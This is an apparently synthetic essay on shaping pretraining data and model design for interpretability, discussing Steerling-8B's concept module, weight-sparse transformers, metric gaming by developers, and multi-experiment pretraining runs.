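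*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared three models that process text from left to right with one that processes it in both directions. By CKA, the three were more similar to one another than to the fourth, and architecture predicted similarity better than data source did. Neighbour overlap did not separate the two groups. The paper does not settle how much of the similarity comes from architecture and how much from shared data, partly because models with different architectures also tend to be trained on different kinds of text.

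Comparisons of existing models can't show how much composition matters, because their corpora overlap and their architectures and objectives often differ. The 12-layer models from Harrasse and colleagues allow a more direct test because they share a design but differ in their data mixtures. Researchers could measure neighbour overlap between those models, separately for each language and for common and rare concepts. A single average would mostly reflect common content, so it could stay high even if the models represented Arabic words for men and women differently.

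Even perfect agreement would not show whether either model has monosemantic neurons, because neighbour overlap, like CKA, doesn't change under rotation.

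## Choosing data to make a model easier to interpret

If the corpus affects how readable a network is, a developer could choose the corpus partly for that purpose. As an optimisation problem, the proposal is:

choose w to maximise I(θ(w)), subject to L(θ(w)) ≤ L(θ(w₀)) + ε

Here w specifies how much training data comes from each source, what the developer adds or rewrites, and the order in which the data appears. θ(w) is the network trained on that data, with the architecture and the amount of computation held fixed. I is an interpretability score, L is the loss on a fixed set of held-out text, and w₀ is the mixture the developer would otherwise have used. The tolerance ε is the increase in loss the developer will accept. Setting ε to 0.02 allows perplexity to rise by about 2 percent.

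A small rise in average loss can hide severe damage to the model's performance on one subject. If a subject makes up 0.1 percent of the held-out text, a rise of 5 in its loss would raise the average by only 0.005. A developer would therefore want a separate limit on the rise in loss for each subject that matters.

Search also takes a lot of compute, because each value of I requires a training run. Trying every combination of five settings for each of five levers would take 3,125 runs. So the developer has to know beforehand which changes are likely to help, and much more is known about the effects of some levers than others.

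### Five levers

A frequency floor is a minimum number of appearances for every fact or concept on a list. Setting one requires the list, reliable counts from the existing corpus, and a threshold. The one to four thousand co-occurrences that Merullo and colleagues found are a poor guide to the threshold for any particular fact.

A developer could also adjust how often facts appear during training. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) did this with invented facts. Every 1,000 training steps, an algorithm measured the probability the model gave the facts and changed their frequency to keep that probability near a rising target. The probability ended at 0.05, below the target of 0.08, and the model answered 25 percent of questions about the facts correctly. The whole experiment used 26 million tokens. The same method could in principle track a relation's linearity instead, but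 the data would then be unreliable evidence of how frequency affects linearity. If the algorithm adjusted each fact separately, the hardest facts would get the most mentions, and frequency could then seem to make facts less readable.

Before paraphrasing, a developer needs to know which facts the corpus always states in the same context. Varied biographies of some people helped Allen-Zhu and Li's models with facts about other people, so rewriting only part of the corpus might be enough. The main risk comes from using a language model to do the rewriting, because its paraphrases may be nearly identical to one another and any mistake it makes about a fact could end up in hundreds of versions.

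Filling in missing combinations takes more prior knowledge, because someone has to divide the world into attributes and decide which combinations are missing only by accident. For example, it makes sense to add "melted apple" but not a poodle that isn't a dog. The number of tokens needed may be manageable. One 30-token sentence for each of a billion combinations comes to 30 billion tokens, or 1.5 percent of a 2-trillion-token corpus, though nobody has shown that one sentence per combination would be enough for a language model.

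Developers have the least guidance when choosing the order of training data. They would have to know in advance which tasks compete for the same circuits. Annealed curricula separated two tasks in small networks, but the separate circuits varied more from run to run than the shared ones did.

Concept labels, by contrast, leave the text unchanged. Annotators label each passage with the concepts it contains, and the network trains to predict the labels as well as the words. This requires a complete list of concepts before training begins, and the network will learn a badly chosen label about as readily as a good one.

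### What a frequency floor would cost

Suppose a developer has 10,000 pairs of subjects and objects that each co-occur 200 times in a corpus of 2 trillion tokens, and wants to raise them all to 2,000. If each new mention takes 30 tokens, the calculation is:

10,000 pairs × 1,800 new mentions × 30 tokens = 540 million tokens

540 million / 2 trillion = 0.027 percent

This is a small amount, and even placing every mention in its own 300-token passage would take only 5.4 billion tokens, or 0.27 percent of the corpus. A long list would be a serious burden. A million pairs, at 30 tokens per mention, would take 54 billion tokens, or 2.7 percent of the corpus, and someone would have to produce 1.8 billion accurate, varied sentences.

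Under these assumptions, the calculation gives an upper limit on the number of extra training tokens. It doesn't show whether the intervention works, because frequency and linearity have so far only been shown to correlate. Thousands of similar synthetic sentences could teach the model to complete those sentences without changing how it handles the fact elsewhere.

The placement of the sentences also matters. A training sequence of 2,048 tokens has room for 68 of them. If all 68 were about musicians and their instruments, Miles Davis would co-occur once with the trumpet and with up to 67 other people's instruments, which would raise the counts for wrong pairs as well as the right one. Spreading the sentences among ordinary documents avoids raising the wrong counts.

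### Steerling-8B

The largest attempt to build interpretability into pretraining is Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model from Guide Labs. Guide Labs trained it on 1.35 trillion tokens, with concept labels throughout the data. Unlike most language models, it learns by filling in masked tokens, and it generates text in blocks of 64 tokens.

Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes how the labels were made.

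1. A language model attached short free-form tags to 44 million passages from 6.6 million documents, which gave about 14 million distinct tags.
2. An algorithm grouped the tags into 80,000 clusters. After removing incoherent clusters, naming the rest and merging near-duplicates, the company had a vocabulary of over 33,000 concepts.
3. A smaller model learned to assign these concepts to any passage and labelled the whole corpus, about 11 billion passages.

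The third step probably added little computation. The labelling model has about 0.6 billion parameters, so at the usual two operations per parameter per token, running it over 1.5 trillion tokens takes roughly 2 percent of the computation used to train Steerling-8B.

The labels enter training through an extra loss. They apply to whole passages, so the model doesn't learn directly which word expresses a concept. It estimates the probability kₜ that the concept is active at each token t, and combines the estimates into the probability that the concept appears somewhere in the passage:

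P = 1 − Πₜ(1 − kₜ)

With three tokens at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2, P is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.64. The loss pushes P towards 1 if the passage has the label and towards 0 if it doesn't. Early in training, the model also predicted words using the correct labels instead of its own estimates. It did so half the time by the end of pretraining, and never by the end of a shorter second phase of 150 billion tokens.

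The architecture contributes a concept module between the last layer and the output. It splits the final activation vector h into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, is a sum of learned vectors, one for each named concept, weighted by how active each concept is. The second, û, does the same for about 100,000 unnamed concepts. The remainder, ε, is whatever k̂ and û leave out. Because the output layer is linear, we can calculate exactly how much each concept adds to the score of each possible next token. If a concept's activity is 0.8 and the inner product of its vector with the output vector for "goal" is 1.5, it adds 1.2 to the score for "goal".

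That exactness comes from the architecture and would hold even if someone shuffled all the labels, because any vector can be split this way, with the remainder making up the difference. Further losses, and a procedure that randomly drops the remainder during training, force the model to use the concepts. The module also covers only the last step of the computation, and Guide Labs say they don't explain every neuron and attention head in the layers below.

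The module has superposition by the usual definition, although they write that it avoids superposition by construction because every concept has its own vector. A model of this size has a few thousand dimensions, so more than 33,000 vectors can't all be at right angles. The module's advantage is that its vectors are known, so nobody has to recover them with an SAE.

### What Steerling-8B cost, and what it shows about data

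The module accounts for about 4 percent of the model's parameters. Steerling-8B averaged a respectable 51.6 on seven benchmarks, compared with a mean of 57.8 for six open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The other models also had different training data and architectures, so the gap doesn't measure how much interpretability lowers performance.

A better comparison uses smaller models with and without the module on the same backbone. Guide Labs concludes from these that the module shifts the curve of loss against computation by a small, fixed amount, so the penalty doesn't grow with computation. The fitted curves are hard to take literally, though. For the masked models, adding the module lowers the estimated loss at infinite computation from 2.66 to 1.94, which would mean that it eventually improves prediction. A likelier explanation is that the vocabulary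 is far too large for the smallest models, which is also how the company explains the steeper curves. At 10 million parameters, the module makes up 89 percent of the network. These runs also used at most about 1/250 of Steerling-8B's computation, so they don't reliably show how much the module affects loss at full size.

After pretraining, steering failed for about a third of the sampled concepts, which never became active however strongly the researchers added their directions. These concepts tended to be the less frequent ones. The second phase therefore included 400 million tokens with labels on individual words, and two losses that rewarded the model for responding to an added direction. In a shorter test of this change, the score for expressing the target concept rose from 1.21 to 1.24 out of 2, and the fluency score rose from 0.99 to 1.14.

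None of the reported experiments isolates the effect of the data. The ablations vary the masking schedule, the number of unnamed concepts, the remainder and how long the correct labels replace predictions. The comparisons with and without the module change the labels, the architecture and the losses at once. Guide Labs did compare four data mixtures for the second phase, but only on capability benchmarks.

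Training two more models would make it much easier to separate the effect of the labels from that of the module. One would have the module but train on labels shuffled between passages, to show how much the scores depend on correct labels. The other would have an ordinary output layer and predict the correct labels as a side task. If its internal directions lined up with the concepts nearly as well as the original model's, most of the alignment would be due to the labels.

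### Changing the network instead

Developers can also keep the same corpus and change the network or its training objective. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) report the strongest results in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, leaving about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few input and output connections.

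The researchers trained the models on Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, they removed as much of a model as they could while keeping the loss on the task at a set level, then counted the connections in the remaining circuit. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss.

One circuit, with only nine connections, determines whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

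A second circuit allowed a harder test, a prediction about new inputs. The circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. If this is right, a long list should dilute the signal and cause mistakes. It did so in both the complete sparse model and dense models of similar ability. However, Gao and colleagues chose these circuits by hand for their apparent simplicity, and each took about a day of a researcher's time. More complex circuits still contained polysemantic parts.

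*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends this to single weights. It finds that many of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. The models tested include a sparse and a dense one built on SimpleStories, which suggests that simple text alone doesn't make weights readable.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. The benefits of changing the corpus are still uncertain, but doing so does not change the amount of computation needed to run the model.

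*Self-Ablating Transformers* describes a method that needs less compute. During training, gates switch off all but the k most relevant units in a layer, and the network has to predict well both with and without the gates. Removing the gates afterward leaves an ordinary transformer. All versions were trained on TinyStories. The circuit that identifies who receives an object shrank from 79 connections to between 30 and 70, depending on the version, while perplexity rose 13 to 22 percent, from 5.73 to between 6.47 and 6.97. The average score for descriptions of neurons rose from 0.41 to 0.46 in the one version tested. Circuit size didn't change steadily with k, so some of the variation is probably noise. The weights became larger overall, so smaller circuits don't require a sparser network.

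Topographic training places the units of a layer on a grid and penalises differences between the weights of neighbours. Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, applied it to image classifiers. For each class, they took the 16 units that responded most to it, copied those units' activations into the network's run on an image of another class, and measured how much the output changed. These units had 1.68 times the effect of 16 random ones without the penalty, and 2.79 times with the strongest penalty. A monosemanticity score for individual neurons, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose only from 0.234 to 0.236.

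Accuracy fell from 61.2 to 59.6 percent. The larger effect appeared in all three training runs, but the difference is highly significant only if the 20 classes in each run count as separate observations. With one average per run, the p-value is 0.08. The monosemanticity score is also based on image classes, so it could fail to detect neurons specialised for a texture or a part of an object.

### Scores that rise for the wrong reason

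The optimisation problem requires a single measure of interpretability, I, but the topographic result implies different solutions for different measures. A developer who optimised neuron scores would have no reason to use the penalty, while one who optimised the concentration of circuits would use as much of it as the accuracy budget allowed.

Whichever score the developer picks, a search will favour any data that raises it, even if the model becomes no easier to understand. Narrower evaluation text makes neurons look monosemantic, and repetitive text can improve SAE scores even in a random network. A network can also become easier to interpret by representing fewer features, as the toy networks did on dense data.

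Concept contribution measures the share of the output's score that comes from concepts rather than the remainder, and Steerling-8B reaches 0.876. Guide Labs note that removing the remainder would raise the measure to 1 by construction, but they kept the remainder because the model predicted worse without it. The measure also counts unnamed concepts. If named concepts contributed 1 unit, unnamed concepts 3 and the remainder 1, concept contribution would be 0.8, but named concepts would account for only 0.2 of the score.

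Chance can also make a mixture look better than it is. Suppose a developer tries 20 equally good mixtures and scores each once. The highest score will on average exceed the mean by 1.9 times the standard deviation between runs. Retraining on the top-scoring mixture with new random seeds would reveal that its advantage was due to chance.

The usual defence is to choose the data with one score and judge the result with others. Interventions are the best candidates for judging it, because removing a neuron has the same effect however flatteringly the neuron is described. The developer should also fix the list of concepts in advance and count a missing concept as a failure. These steps make gaming harder but don't rule it out, since two scores can share a weakness. For example, an SAE score and a neuron-description score would both improve on narrower text.

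### Whether models need superposition

Superposition exists because it lowers the loss, so a model without it might be worse. Results from the toy mixtures of experts partly support this. Chaudhari and colleagues found that dense networks reached a reconstruction loss about 0.03 to 0.08 lower than mixtures with the same total number of parameters. In one comparison, a dense network stored ten features and a mixture stored eight. But as the number of experts increased, the mixtures came close to the dense networks' loss with even less superposition. Features assigned to different experts don't interfere with each other, so the choice of expert partly replaces overlap between features.

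Weight-sparse transformers show a similar tradeoff. At a fixed size, making the weights sparser improves interpretability but worsens the loss. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both. A developer may therefore be able to make a model more interpretable without worsening its loss by using a larger network, although Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping their models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

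The objection is weaker against choosing data, since none of the five levers requires eliminating superposition, and overlapping directions can still be readable. But capacity is limited, so raising 10,000 facts above their thresholds might push others below theirs, and a score computed only on the 10,000 would not reflect that loss. The test set should therefore include concepts the developer did not promote.

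### Who chooses the concepts

A frequency floor or a set of labels reflects what somebody thought worth listing. Guide Labs tried to avoid this by deriving its vocabulary of concepts from the corpus. It then tested whether people recognised the concepts. Nine people looked at the words most strongly associated with each of 100 concepts, without seeing its name. They judged the words to form a recognisable concept in 55 percent of responses and found them incoherent or noisy in 17 percent. In a second test, on 34 of the concepts, the generated names fitted the words slightly better than names other people had written (3.98 against 3.50 out of 5). These results suggest that the generated names work well for recognisable concepts, but that some entries in the vocabulary are not concepts.

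A vocabulary derived from the corpus also reflects the corpus's emphasis. Science accounts for 38 percent of the concepts in Steerling-8B, and only 8 of the 33,732 labels fall into the category the company calls alignment-relevant. Someone worried about deception might have to rely on the unnamed concepts, and would then face the usual problem of working out what a direction means.

A direction's name can also be correct but incomplete. If the direction for "sports" comes to carry information about gender as well, its contribution to each prediction is still exact, but its name doesn't mention gender. This is called concept leakage. Using the correct labels in place of the model's estimates is meant to reduce it, but Steerling-8B no longer uses them this way by the end of training.

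It makes sense to treat the list of concepts as a minimum. Steerling-8B can also represent concepts that nobody specified, and researchers can examine these with the same tools they use on other models. Frequency floors and paraphrases commit the developer to less, because they make a fact more common or vary its wording without determining how the network represents it. A poor choice of facts or paraphrases wastes some tokens but doesn't give anything a misleading name.

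### Many experiments in one training run

Comparing datasets is difficult in practice because even a small comparison requires pretraining several models, and pretraining Steerling-8B alone took about 161,000 GPU-hours. Bordt and Pawelczyk propose avoiding most of this computation by running many experiments in a single pretraining run. A language model learns about thousands of unrelated things during pretraining, so small changes to the data about some of them may not affect what it learns about the others.

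They retrained OLMo-2-1B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 210 billion tokens with data for ten experiments inserted. The insertions changed 3.7 billion tokens, or 1.8 percent of the total. The experiments included invented facts, arithmetic problems, leaked test questions and hidden trigger phrases. Five repeated earlier studies and gave the same qualitative results. The original OLMo-2-1B serves as the control because it saw the same data in the same order, apart from the insertions. On 10,000 test questions unrelated to the experiments, the original scored 55.5 percent and the modified model 55.2 percent.

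The method depends on the experiments being independent, which means that the outcome of each has the same distribution whether or not the others are present. Bordt and Pawelczyk test for this before the main run:

1. Take a partly trained checkpoint and train it for a few more steps, with about 1 percent of the text coming from one experiment.
2. Measure the outcomes of all the experiments, not just that one.
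3. Repeat this for each experiment, and once more with all of them together.

The resulting table shows how each experiment affects every outcome. The researchers checked the test on benchmarks that ought to affect one another. Training on the answers to one set of science questions raised accuracy on a harder set by 6.2 percentage points, so the test can detect a dependence. It found none among the experiments, although it wasn't suitable for one of the ten. It might also miss interactions that build up slowly, because it uses only a few steps of extra training.

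This approach is well suited to testing the effects of frequency and wording. A researcher could invent 60 relations, each with its own 100 subjects, and assign them at random to three groups of 20. Each fact would appear 200 times in the first group, 2,000 times in the same words in the second, and 2,000 times in varied words in the third. At 30 tokens a mention, the groups would take up 12, 120 and 120 million tokens, or 0.12 percent of a 210-billion-token run in total. Fitting a linear map to each relation after training would show whether frequency makes relations linear, and whether repetition in the same words is enough. Because the relations are assigned at random, the alternative explanations for the existing correlation would no longer apply.

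All the facts in a relation have to be assigned to the same group, since one linear map covers them all. No subject should appear in two groups either, because a person who is well represented in one could improve the results in another.

Other data choices still need to be tested in separate training runs, because a single network has only one order of training data and one overall level of text complexity. An SAE fitted to that network also gives only one set of scores for everything it learned. Bordt and Pawelczyk likewise expect dependencies between experiments in the same run when one changes a large part of the corpus or when two target similar behaviour.
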